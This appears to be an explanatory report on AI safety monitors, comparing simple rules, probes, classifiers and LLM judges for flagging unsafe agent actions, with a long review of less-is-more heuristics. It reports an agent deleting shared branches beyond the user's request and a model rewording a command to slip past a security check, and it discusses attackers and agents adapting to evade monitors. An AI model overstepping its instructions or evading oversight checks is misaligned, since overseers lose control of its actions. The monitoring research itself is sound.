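# When a simple monitor that ignores information should beat a learned classifier at flagging unsafe AI actions

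## What monitors do and what it means for them to ignore information

An AI monitor is a procedure that reads what an AI system receives, produces or does, and decides whether to flag it as unsafe. Companies run monitors on chatbots and on agents, which are language models that work in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the results. Psychologists who study human judgment have found that a simple rule that ignores part of the available information can sometimes predict new cases better than a model that uses all of it. This report is about whether an AI monitor can also do better by reading less or by weighing what it reads less finely.

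Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, keeps an internal log of cases in which its coding agent went further than the user wanted. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of them. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. It can exist on one person's machine, on a server that a team shares, or both.) The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

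A monitor could check several things before letting that command run. The command shows that the action is destructive and reaches a shared server. The user's request shows how vague the instruction was. The agent's written reasoning might contain a useful admission of doubt, or a persuasive argument that the user obviously meant the server too. The results of earlier tool calls include the list of branches, perhaps with the names of the people who last worked on them. The transcript may not show the state of the system, such as whether a backup exists, so a monitor may have to check it directly. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can do this with read-only checks but rarely does, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but none of the agent's hidden reasoning.

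### Four kinds of monitor

A fixed rule is a condition that a person writes down in advance, without fitting it to data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading a file or searching text, and it runs them without further checks. Codex confines commands to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine, and users can add rules that let commands with a certain beginning run outside it. Such a rule can be narrow, like one that allows `cargo test`, which runs a program's tests. But a rule that allows everything beginning with `python` allows almost anything a computer can do, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had written that rule. Fixed limits still handle most actions. In an illustrative snapshot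 of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an output. Because the model already computes these numbers, a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google to deploy probes against cyber-misuse in its Gemini models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a probe that screens all of that model's traffic for material related to cyberattacks.

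Anthropic's probe sends whatever it flags to a learned classifier, a monitor whose weights are fitted to labelled examples of safe and unsafe cases. A probe has fitted weights too, but it reads activations where other classifiers read text. The classifier here is a language model that Anthropic trained on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the successor model also has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Outside the large companies, a common choice is Llama Guard, a family of small open models trained to sort text into categories of hazard. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for checking an agent's commands before they run, points to a weakness in using such a content filter on actions. The filter's verdict on `rm -rf /`, a command to erase everything on a Unix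 machine, will depend on the surrounding text, even though the important fact is that the command can't be undone.

An LLM judge is a language model that works from written instructions, without training on labelled cases for the task. OpenAI uses one, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, to approve or deny actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Claude Code's "auto mode" does much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic calls this component a classifier, but it is an LLM judge in the sense used here because it runs on a prompt with more than twenty rules about what to block.

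### Error rates and the base rate

A monitor's miss rate is the share of unsafe cases it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe cases it flags. A stricter threshold usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-positive rate. How many of the monitor's flags are correct depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are unsafe.

Suppose 100 of a million agent actions are unsafe, and a monitor catches 90% of the unsafe actions and flags 1% of the safe ones. It correctly flags 90 unsafe actions and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The table compares this with a test set of the same size in which half the actions are unsafe.

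| | Agent traffic | Balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unsafe actions | 100 | 500,000 |
| True flags | 90 | 450,000 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 98.9% |

In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When unsafe actions are rare, this expression depends mostly on *f*. Halving the miss rate in the example adds 5 true flags. Halving the false-positive rate removes about 5,000 false ones, but the rate would have to fall to about 0.009% before half the flags were right. Informedness, the share of unsafe cases caught minus the share of safe cases flagged, is 0.89 in both columns. It is therefore a fair way to compare monitors across datasets with different base rates, but it is of little use for estimating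 the workload a monitor creates.

The harm from ten thousand false flags depends on what happens after each one. If a person must read them all, the monitor in the example is close to useless. In Claude Code, a false flag normally causes one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way. Codex works similarly. In the OpenAI snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of the 720 actions it received. The agent found a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

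The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented, but it may be plausible. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that a monitor at OpenAI covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of which came from the company's own testers. Both figures leave out the unsafe actions that the monitors missed, so the true base rate is unknown.

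The same scarcity makes miss rates hard to measure. Anthropic could estimate its action monitor's false-positive rate from 10,000 real tool calls, but it had only 52 real cases of an overeager agent from which to estimate the miss rate, so each case moves that rate by almost two percentage points. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations, and they measure safety on synthetic ones. Published miss rates therefore often describe artificial cases and may not hold for real ones.

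### Four kinds of distribution shift

That assumption is about distribution shift, which is any difference between the cases people used to build a monitor and the cases they later run it on. There are several kinds of shift, and a monitor can keep working under one kind but fail under another.

A monitor may receive inputs of a kind it wasn't trained on. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. An attack means the same thing in a long prompt, but it takes up a smaller part of the text, so a probe that averages over the whole text dilutes its signal.

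The share of unsafe cases may change while everything else stays the same. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that misuse is rare in the world but common in any benchmark designed to study it. In the main part of their benchmark that deals with harmful requests split into innocent-looking pieces, 582 of 1,165 transcripts are harmful. A classifier that learns its probabilities from such an even mixture will greatly overestimate the risk in deployment. Suppose it gives an action a 99% chance of being unsafe, and that figure is exactly right for the mixture. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same evidence supports a chance of only about 1%. This shift is the easiest to correct if someone knows the new base rate, because the ranking of cases from least to most suspicious stays correct and only the threshold has to move.

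A cue's meaning can change. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 blocked requests to search source code for security holes. For Fable 5.1, the company decided to allow these requests because it judged that people who have the source code are mostly defenders. It kept blocking the same searches in compiled programs, where attackers are more common. A classifier fitted to the old labels would keep flagging requests that are now acceptable, and moving its threshold would not fix this. Cues can also change meaning without any decision by the operator. Deleting a branch on the server is trivial in a project with one author but may destroy a colleague's work in a project with twenty.

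Finally, someone may adapt to the monitor. An attacker may reword a request until it gets through, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. The agent can also adapt. In one incident Anthropic describes, a malfunctioning security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's version-control commands, and the model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not recognise it. Auto mode, a separate monitor, blocked the rewritten command. Adaptation differs from the other shifts because the monitor itself causes it. Even a varied test set cannot measure adaptation if it was collected before anyone had a reason to evade the monitor.

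### Two senses of "simple"

People call a monitor simple for two reasons, which a formal description helps to distinguish. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view (the part of the record it receives), its cadence (when it makes a judgment) and its scoring function (how it converts what it receives into a suspicion score).

In the first sense, a monitor is simple if its scoring function has few weights or weights fixed in advance. One example is a rule that counts warning signs and flags an action when it finds three. Another is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and averages the result over the text. But a linear probe has a wide input, because the activations come from the model's processing of the whole prompt.

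In the second sense, a monitor is simple when it receives little information, even if it is complex internally. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes what it calls a myopic monitor. GPT-5 Nano receives one message or tool call at a time and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the action if the score reaches 0.5. The monitor does not receive the earlier conversation or its own past verdicts. Its scoring function is an entire language model, which is far more complex than a short list of weights. In the branch example, this monitor would receive the command to delete branches on a server but not the user's request.

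Evidence for one kind of simplicity does not automatically support the other. A short list of fixed weights can beat fitted weights when examples are few or unrepresentative, because the fitted weights then reflect accidents of the sample. An LLM judge has no weights fitted to labelled cases for its task, so hiding half the transcript from it cannot prevent that error. If the hiding helps, it must do so in another way, such as by removing text that would have misled the judge. Likewise, if a judge improves when it no longer reads the agent's excuses, that is no reason to replace a well-fitted classifier with a count of warning signs.

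An experiment can separate the effect of what a monitor is given from the effect of what it assesses by changing only one of them at a time. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues compare include two that assess the agent's current action after each of its messages. One is given only the current message, and the other is also given everything before it. If both use the same underlying model, any difference in their results comes from how much they are given.

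### The question in testable form

The testable question is which monitor has the lower error on cases from a source it has not seen, where a source is one dataset, setting or period. To answer it, the tester has to hold back whole sources, because the usual test set, a random tenth of the examples, comes from the same sources as the rest and shares their quirks. Kramár and colleagues come close to this. Their test data include long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and automated attacks, none of which were in their probes' training data. They also chose their thresholds on data that differ from the test data.

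A fixed rule or an LLM judge has no training set in the ordinary sense, but someone wrote the rule or the prompt with certain cases in mind and picked a threshold that worked on them. A new source should therefore count as "not seen" only if that person hadn't looked at it before making those choices. Otherwise, the simple monitor has an advantage that the learned classifier lacks.

"Lower error" also needs a precise definition, since any monitor can reduce its misses by flagging more. One solution is to compare miss rates at the same false-positive rate, though the choice of that rate can decide which monitor does better. Pramod and colleagues allow monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would mean as many as 100,000 false flags per million harmless transcripts. A monitor that leads at 10% may trail at 0.1%, where a busy deployment would have to operate. The result depends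 just as much on what the simple monitor is compared with. Almost any sensible rule can beat a classifier trained carelessly on a few hundred examples from one dataset, so the comparison should be with a capable LLM judge or a well-regularised classifier (one whose weights are constrained during training so that it doesn't fit every detail of the examples).

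## The original less-is-more result, its explanation and the main objection

Psychologists first asked whether ignoring information can help on problems much like a monitor's. Someone has several inconclusive pieces of evidence, called cues, and must infer which of two options scores higher on something they can't observe yet. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton review the tests of two very simple methods for doing this, tallying and take-the-best. They define a less-is-more effect as one where extra information or computation lowers accuracy even when it takes no extra time or effort. This differs from the familiar trade-off of accepting a worse answer to save time.

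### Tallying and take-the-best on one table

Tallying counts the cues that favor each option and picks the option with the higher count. Someone using the rule needs to know the direction of each cue (whether its presence points to a higher or a lower score) but not its strength.

Take-the-best relies on an ordering. It goes through the cues from the most valid to the least, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that this cue favours. If no cue separates the two, it guesses. The validity of a cue is its record on past pairs,

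*v* = *R* / (*R* + *W*),

where *R* counts the pairs in which the cue pointed to the right option and *W* those in which it pointed to the wrong one. Pairs that tie on the cue count for neither.

The invented table below lists five past actions of a coding agent, ordered by the harm they did, and two new ones. A 1 means the cue is present.

| Action | Irreversible | Reaches a shared system | User did not ask for it |
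|---|---|---|---|
| A (most harm) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E (least harm) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Validity | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| New action X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New action Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Irreversibility separates A and B from the other three actions, which makes six pairs, and the irreversible action did more harm in all six. The shared-system cue also separates six pairs but is wrong in one, since C did more harm than D even though only D reached a shared system. The last cue is right in four of six pairs.

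To decide which of the new actions is more dangerous, take-the-best stops at the first column and picks X. Tallying gives Y two points and X one, so it picks Y.

Neither method considers how the cues overlap. Both irreversible actions in the table also reached a shared system, so the second cue adds less to the first than its validity of 0.83 suggests. A variant called greedy take-the-best corrects for this by recomputing each cue's validity on only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Irreversibility leaves four pairs undecided: A–B, C–D, C–E and D–E. The shared-system cue is right on one of these and wrong on another, while the "did not ask" cue is right on all three that it decides. The greedy variant therefore swaps the second and third cues, based on two comparisons for the shared-system cue and three for the other. Linear regression, the standard statistical method for such problems,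 also accounts for overlap because it fits all the cue weights together.

A monitor usually evaluates one action at a time instead of comparing two. Tallying adapts easily, since an operator can flag any action with at least a set number of warning signs. The single-case counterpart of take-the-best is the fast-and-frugal tree, a short ordered list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the decision.

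### Twenty datasets and a contest about cities

In the 1970s Robyn Dawes and others found that linear models with equal weights, or even random ones, predicted almost as well as regression and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that distinguished colleagues told Dawes at conferences that this was impossible, and that a journal at first rejected his paper with Corrigan. The doubters had one fair complaint, which was that these early comparisons, summarised by Dawes in 1979, tested regression on new cases but did not test equal weighting, or tallying, in the same way.

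Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) repeated the comparison with both methods under cross-validation, fitting each to one part of the data and scoring it on the rest. They used 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a regression textbook. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. Regression fitted the training half better than tallying did but predicted the other half worse. Take-the-best predicted better than either, and used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two.

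*The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) gives the accuracy of each method in that study, including some that retellings usually omit.

| Method | What it ignores | Correct on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One cue at a time, in random order | Size of cue values, weights, correlations, later cues | 65% |
| Regression on yes-or-no cues | Size of cue values | 68% |
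| Tallying | Size of cue values, weights, correlations | 69% |
| Take-the-best on yes-or-no cues | Size of cue values, correlations, later cues | 71% |
| Naive Bayes | Size of cue values, correlations | 73% |
| Regression on the original values | Nothing | 76% |
| Take-the-best on the original values | Correlations, later cues | 76% |

The less-is-more effect in this table is real but small, and it depends on the version of regression. The regression that lost had received only coarse cues, such as whether a value was above or below the median. With the original numbers, regression matched the best version of take-the-best and beat tallying by seven points. Among the methods restricted to yes-or-no cues, naive Bayes did best. It uses every cue and accounts for each one's validity, but combines them as if they were independent. These figures support ignoring correlations more than they support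 ignoring cues.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with stronger methods than regression: a three-layer neural network, a program that grows decision trees, and two methods that compare each new case with stored ones, including the nearest-neighbour classifier. The task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using yes-or-no cues such as whether the city has a team in the top football league. Take-the-best matched or beat all the other methods when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when the set was larger.

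Brighton (2006) then found a flaw in the scoring. Chater and colleagues had tested every method on all the cities, including those it had trained on. This favours methods that memorise, and the advantage grows with the training set. When Brighton scored the methods only on cities they had not trained on, take-the-best led at every sample size, including the large samples where it had previously trailed.

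Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, repeated the comparison with 83 cities, nine cues and 5,000 random splits. The competing models included logistic regression (regression for yes-or-no outcomes) and a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. Take-the-best won at nearly all sample sizes. Still, 83 cities is a tiny dataset, and none of the competing models started with any knowledge of cities. A language model trained on an encyclopedia would not have to learn from 20 examples that large cities tend to have airports.

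### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting up the error of a prediction. Imagine fitting a method many times, each time to a different sample of the same size, and collecting its predictions for one new case. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance measures how widely the single predictions scatter around their own average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. For squared errors,

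expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

For right-or-wrong decisions, error doesn't split as neatly into bias and variance, but the idea still applies. A rule with nothing to learn has no variance, because its answers don't depend on the training sample, though its bias may be large.

A simulation in the same paper shows how bias and variance trade off. The true temperature curve is a polynomial of degree three, and each sample consists of 30 noisy readings from it. Polynomials of degree one and two can't follow the curve, so they are biased. Polynomials of degree three or higher have no such bias, but their prediction error rises with each added degree because the extra terms fit the noise. A polynomial of degree two predicts better than one of degree ten, even though only the latter could match the true curve exactly.

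The same reasoning applies to correlations between cues. Take two cues on a common scale, with mean zero and variance one, and a correlation of *r* between them. The sample has *n* cases, and the outcomes contain noise with variance σ². If a regression fits both weights together, each estimated weight has a variance of

σ² / [*n*(1 − *r*²)].

If someone fits each cue on its own, for the same cue values, the variance of each estimated weight is only σ²/*n*. But the estimates are biased because each includes part of the other cue's effect. The first weight averages *w*₁ + *rw*₂ instead of the true *w*₁.

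Suppose there are 20 cases, the noise is normally distributed with variance one, the correlation is 0.9 and both true weights are 0.3. The joint estimates have a standard deviation of 0.51, and regression gives a particular cue the wrong sign in about 28% of samples. The separate estimates average 0.57, almost twice the true weight, but their standard deviation is 0.22 and they have the wrong sign only about 0.5% of the time. Doubling both weights doesn't change which of two options scores higher, but getting a sign wrong can.

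Even weights with the wrong sign have little effect on predictions when the two cues agree, because an overestimate of one weight comes with an underestimate of the other and the errors largely cancel. The errors matter when the cues disagree. At a correlation of 0.9, such cases are rare in the training data, but they may not stay rare in deployment.

A correlation of 0.9 is also extreme. The average absolute correlation between cues in the 20 datasets was 0.31, and a correlation of that size between two cues raises the variance of their fitted weights by only about 11%. Chance correlations between cues are a greater problem in small samples. With 20 cases and ten truly independent, normally distributed cues, chance correlations alone more than double the variance of jointly fitted weights.

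Besides introducing bias, fitting each cue alone treats the effects of all the other cues as noise. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments to show when this matters. In the binary environment, the objects are numbers and the cues are their binary digits. With three cues, for example, the number 5 has the cue values 1, 0 and 1. The cues are uncorrelated, and each digit outweighs all the later ones together, so take-the-best would never make a mistake if it knew the right order. In the Guttman environment, each object has all the cues of the object ranked just below it and one more. The cues are strongly correlated, and any cue that separates two objects points to the right one.

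Take-the-best lost to its greedy variant in the binary environment and beat it in the Guttman environment. Take-the-best was unbiased in both, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference. In the binary environment, the *k*-th digit has an overall validity of 1/2 + 1/2^*k*, which is 1 for the first digit, 0.75 for the second and about 0.52 for the sixth. With a small sample, take-the-best will therefore often put the later digits in the wrong order or even learn them backwards. The greedy variant judges each digit only on pairs that tie on all the earlier digits, where it is always right. In the Guttman environment, every cue has a validity of 1 on all pairs, so take-the-best learns the same thing from almost any sample, while the greedy variant soon runs out of undecided pairs for learning about the remaining cues.

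Ignoring correlations can therefore make a rule less accurate, even when its form fits the problem exactly. It often seems to help in natural data. Brighton and Gigerenzer cite an analysis of a contest to predict who would buy insurance, in which variance accounted for most of the differences between eight classes of model and naive Bayes did best. They conclude that variance is always critical in practice, but one contest is weak evidence for such a general claim.

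### The conditions for a simple rule to win

Gigerenzer and Brighton review literature that identifies four conditions. The first two favour simple rules in general, while the effect of the other two depends on the rule.

- The outcome is hard to predict. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) put the limit for tallying at cues that together explain half of the variation in the outcome or less.
- There are few cases for each cue. The same authors give a ratio of ten to one or lower.
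- The cues are correlated. If they largely repeat one another, it matters little how one weights them, and a rule that stops at the first one misses little.
- One cue outweighs the rest. If the weight of each cue is at least as large as the sum of all the later weights (as with 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), take-the-best makes the same decisions as a linear model with those weights.

The third condition is in dispute. Einhorn and Hogarth found that correlated cues favour tallying. But in a table in their own paper, Gigerenzer and Brighton draw on later work by Hogarth and Karelaia to recommend tallying when redundancy is low and the cues are about equally valid. The evidence is more consistent for take-the-best, which did well with highly correlated cues in both Dieckmann and Rieskamp (2007) and the Guttman simulation.

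The last condition is weaker than it looks because it only concerns bias. Under this condition, take-the-best would be right if someone already knew the order of the cues, but it lost in the binary environment, which meets the condition perfectly. The condition is also unfavorable to tallying, which does worst when one cue should get most of the weight.

An operator can check the ratio of cases to cues by counting. Tallying has tended to do well when there are fewer than ten cases per cue. If the unsafe cases are the scarce ones, a classifier that weighs six or more cues and learns from Anthropic's 52 real examples of an overeager agent falls in that range. Synthetic examples would raise the count, but they come from a different source. Checking whether unsafe actions are hard to predict from the available cues is more difficult, because it requires labelled cases.

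### The Bayesian objection

Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is the reason. Their argument starts from ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖².

The first term measures how badly the weighted cues *Xw* fit the outcomes *y*. The second penalizes large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty expresses a prior, an expectation about the weights before any data arrive. Here the prior is a bell curve centred on zero, which narrows as θ grows.

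Suppose the modeller knows the direction of each cue and cuts off the half of the curve on the wrong side of zero. Parpart and colleagues prove that as the curve narrows without limit, every weight approaches zero, but the ratio between any two weights approaches one. A comparison between two options depends only on which has the larger total, so it doesn't matter that the weights are tiny. The model therefore becomes tallying, a vote in which every cue counts the same. As the curve widens without limit, the model becomes a regression with the signs of the weights fixed, so tallying and regression are two ends of one scale.

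A second model does the same for take-the-best. Its penalty falls only on the part of the weights that reflects correlations between cues. At infinite strength each cue has the weight it would have as the only cue in the regression, and this equals 2*v* − 1, where *v* is its validity. In the table of agent actions the weights would be 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Deciding by the largest weight that separates the options gives take-the-best, which picks X. (Adding up the weights on each side would leave X and Y exactly tied.)

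If the simple rules are extreme settings of a dial, an intermediate setting may do better. Parpart and colleagues tested about 21 settings on each of the 20 classic datasets, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. When they supplied the cue directions, an intermediate setting did best on all 20 datasets, and regression, at one extreme, beat tallying, at the other. When the methods had to learn the directions themselves, the less-is-more result returned for the two smaller training sizes, with tallying beating ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beating it on 18. Intermediate settings again did best.

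Getting the direction of some cues wrong therefore had much to do with regression's original loss. Simulations by Katsikopoulos and colleagues with very small samples support this. When take-the-best learned from only two objects, its accuracy correlated at 0.6 to 0.7 with the number of cue directions it got right. The correlation between its accuracy and how well the learned cue order matched the true order was at most 0.2 at every sample size.

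An infinitely strong prior also can't change when the data contradict it. Parpart and colleagues show this on one of the datasets, where the task is to use ten cues to pick the more expensive of two houses from a set of 22. Take-the-best was more accurate than regression after training on 20 pairs, but less accurate after 100.

Two details of the method favour the objection. First, Parpart and colleagues split the data by pairs, so a house in a test pair had often appeared in training pairs too. When they split by objects instead, accuracy fell for every method, especially those close to ordinary regression, though the overall pattern stayed the same. The second detail, which matters more in practice, is that the best setting could be identified only by scoring all the settings on new cases. Someone with 20 labelled pairs can't do that. They could set aside some pairs to choose a setting,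 but they would then have fewer to learn from.

Defenders of simple rules can reply that one still needs a way to find a good prior. Parpart and colleagues partly answer this. They found that the best setting for a given dataset was roughly the same at every training size, so a setting found on a large dataset might also work for a small one of the same kind. People's general knowledge is another source. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked people to guess the direction of 51 cues in ten of the datasets. In most of these datasets, take-the-best with the guessed directions was as accurate as one would expect after it had learned the order of the cues from half the objects.

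A monitor's designer also has this kind of knowledge, and doesn't need labelled cases to see, for example, that an irreversible action is more worrying than a reversible one. But the designer can give the same knowledge to a learned classifier by fixing the signs of its weights, and regression improved enough with this help to overtake tallying. Brighton and Gigerenzer themselves describe equal weights as an extreme case of shrinkage, so the two camps agree on the mathematics. They disagree about how often someone with little data can find a better amount of shrinkage than that extreme. Either way, a count of warning signs should be compared with a classifier that has fixed signs and moderate shrinkage.

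Parpart and colleagues also conclude that discarding information is never optimal. This holds if the model is correctly specified, which requires new cases to arise in the same way as the training cases.

### Why very large models do not follow the textbook curve

Large neural networks can predict new cases well even when they have more weights than training examples, although the trade-off between bias and variance seems to suggest otherwise. In the textbook picture, error on new cases falls as a model becomes complex enough to capture the pattern, then rises as it begins to fit noise. But if the model keeps growing past the point where it fits every training example perfectly, the error often falls again, which researchers call double descent. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the true curve is a polynomial of degree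 three. Polynomials of degree one and twenty predict it badly, but those of degree three and one thousand predict it well.

When a model has more weights than it needs, many different settings fit the training data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one is used. Suppose two cues always occur together in the training data and their joint effect is 0.6. Any two weights that add up to 0.6 fit perfectly, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.3 and 0.3. A method that picks the fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares will therefore give equal weights to cues it can't tell apart, much as tallying does, even without an explicit rule to ignore information.

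Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what a model can represent. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The method minimises

(misfit to the data) + Σ γ^*j* *w*ⱼ², with γ > 1,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of the term of degree *j*. If the data lie on a straight line, the penalty keeps the higher terms at zero. If the data follow a complicated curve, the better fit is worth the penalty. Wilson compared a polynomial of degree 15 that had this penalty with plain polynomials of degree 2 and 15, on three problems and with training sets of various sizes. The penalised version was as good as or better than the others throughout. For this reason Wilson considers the word "trade-off" a misnomer: a flexible model with the right preferences can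 have low bias and low variance together.

Researchers disagree about why neural networks have such a preference without an explicit penalty. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) presents the common view that it comes from the training algorithm. Wilson argues that the algorithm's bias isn't necessary. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks still performed competitively on new cases. He argues that as networks get larger, the simple settings that fit the data come to outnumber the complicated ones that fit it. A setting is simple in this sense if the trained model can be compressed into a short description.

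A long-standing theorem makes the connection between short descriptions and accuracy precise. Let the error of a rule lie between 0 and 1, and let *P* be the weight that a prior, fixed in advance, gives to that rule. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

Suppose *P* halves with every extra bit needed to write down the rule. With 10,000 training examples, a 1,000-bit rule then has a margin of about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a 100-bit rule has a margin of about 6 points. The formula does not include the number of weights. Researchers whom Wilson cites used a bound of this kind to show that an image classifier with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of new images from a standard test collection.

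For monitors, this means that size alone is a poor reason to expect overfitting. A large pretrained network adapted with a few hundred labelled examples has not learned all its weights from those examples, and it may strongly prefer some of the rules that fit them over others. An LLM judge has no weights fitted to labelled cases, so its errors are more likely to come from its instructions or its pretraining. Neither the tests on the 20 datasets nor the city contest included a model like these.

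Dubova and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, nevertheless report little evidence that complex models beat models with a few important variables at predicting whether offenders will reoffend or what will become of children in fragile families. These outcomes are noisy, as the first of the four conditions requires. They consider it an open question how well very large models generalise to entirely new settings. The theorem above doesn't cover such settings, because it assumes that the training examples and the new cases come from the same distribution.

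## What distribution shift adds to the argument

The tests in the previous section involved no distribution shift, so they do not show that simple rules cope well with it. Brighton and Gigerenzer split the 83 German cities at random, so the training and test cities came from the same list and the cues related to city size in the same way in both. They also define variance by comparing samples from one population, where those relationships stay the same. Take-the-best did well because its predictions depended little on which German cities were in the sample. That is no reason to expect it to do well on cities in Brazil, where an airport may be a weaker sign of size.

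Some studies in the same literature do test predictions on later data. Brighton and Gigerenzer describe one by Wübben and Wangenheim (2008), who compared a statistical model of customers' purchases with a rule that counts a customer as lost after a certain number of months without buying. They fitted the model to 40 weeks of data and tested both methods on the next 40. The rule was right about 83% of an apparel firm's customers and 77% of an airline's, against 75% and 74% for the model, and the two tied at a music retailer. These tests are closer to how people use a monitor, but we can't tell from them whether the model lost because its sample was small or because customers changed. The rule also drew on information outside the data, since its cut-off came from experienced managers, who had presumably seen more than 40 weeks of trade.

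### A cue whose weight varies between sources

A small model can separate the two explanations. It is an original calculation from standard ingredients, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a monitor predicts the harm *y* of an action from one cue *x*, which has mean zero and variance one. In source *k*,

*y* = *w*ₖ*x* + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². The true weight *w*ₖ differs from source to source, with mean μ and variance τ². A developer pools *N* examples, taken equally from *K* sources, and fits one weight to all of them. This learned weight is right on average, but it misses μ for two reasons: the developer has only some of the possible sources, and the examples are noisy. Its variance is

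*V* = τ²/*K* + σ²/*N*.

The developer then runs the monitor on a new source with a true weight of its own. Excess error is the squared error beyond the noise. If the monitor uses the weight *a*, its excess error, averaged over possible new sources, is τ² + (*a* − μ)². Every monitor pays the first term, because nobody knows the new source's weight in advance. The second term depends on how the developer chose *a*:

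- a learned weight has an excess error of τ² + *V*
- dropping the cue, which means a weight of zero, has an excess error of τ² + μ²
- a weight fixed in advance at *w* has an excess error of τ² + (*w* − μ)².

Dropping the cue therefore beats learning its weight when μ² is below *V*, and a fixed weight beats learning when (*w* − μ)² is below *V*. The developer can also shrink the learned weight by multiplying it by a number between zero and one. The best multiplier is

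μ² / (μ² + *V*),

which brings the excess error down to τ² + μ²*V*/(μ² + *V*). This is always lower than the error from dropping the cue, in line with the finding of Parpart and colleagues that some intermediate amount of shrinkage beats ignoring information.

The table gives the excess error for μ = 0.3, τ = 0.5, σ = 1 and 10,000 examples in total.

| Sources | Learned weight | Learned weight, best shrinkage | Cue dropped | Weight fixed at 0.2 |
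|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With one source, dropping the cue works better than learning its weight, even with 10,000 examples, but learning works better once there are three or more sources. The fixed weight of 0.2 outperforms both until there are about 25 sources, even though it is a third lower than it should be.

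More examples from the same source barely help. Going from 10,000 examples to ten million lowers the error in the first row from 0.5001 to 0.5000. If the weight were the same in every source, a developer could learn it as precisely from four examples as this developer does from 10,000. If the cue takes only the values −1 and 1, five examples, each from a different source, are as good as 10,000 from one source. The less-is-more argument therefore still applies under distribution shift, but the relevant sample size is the number of sources. A hundred thousand synthetic transcripts that one model wrote from one prompt may count as a single source, and so may the 52 real cases of an overeager agent from Anthropic's log.

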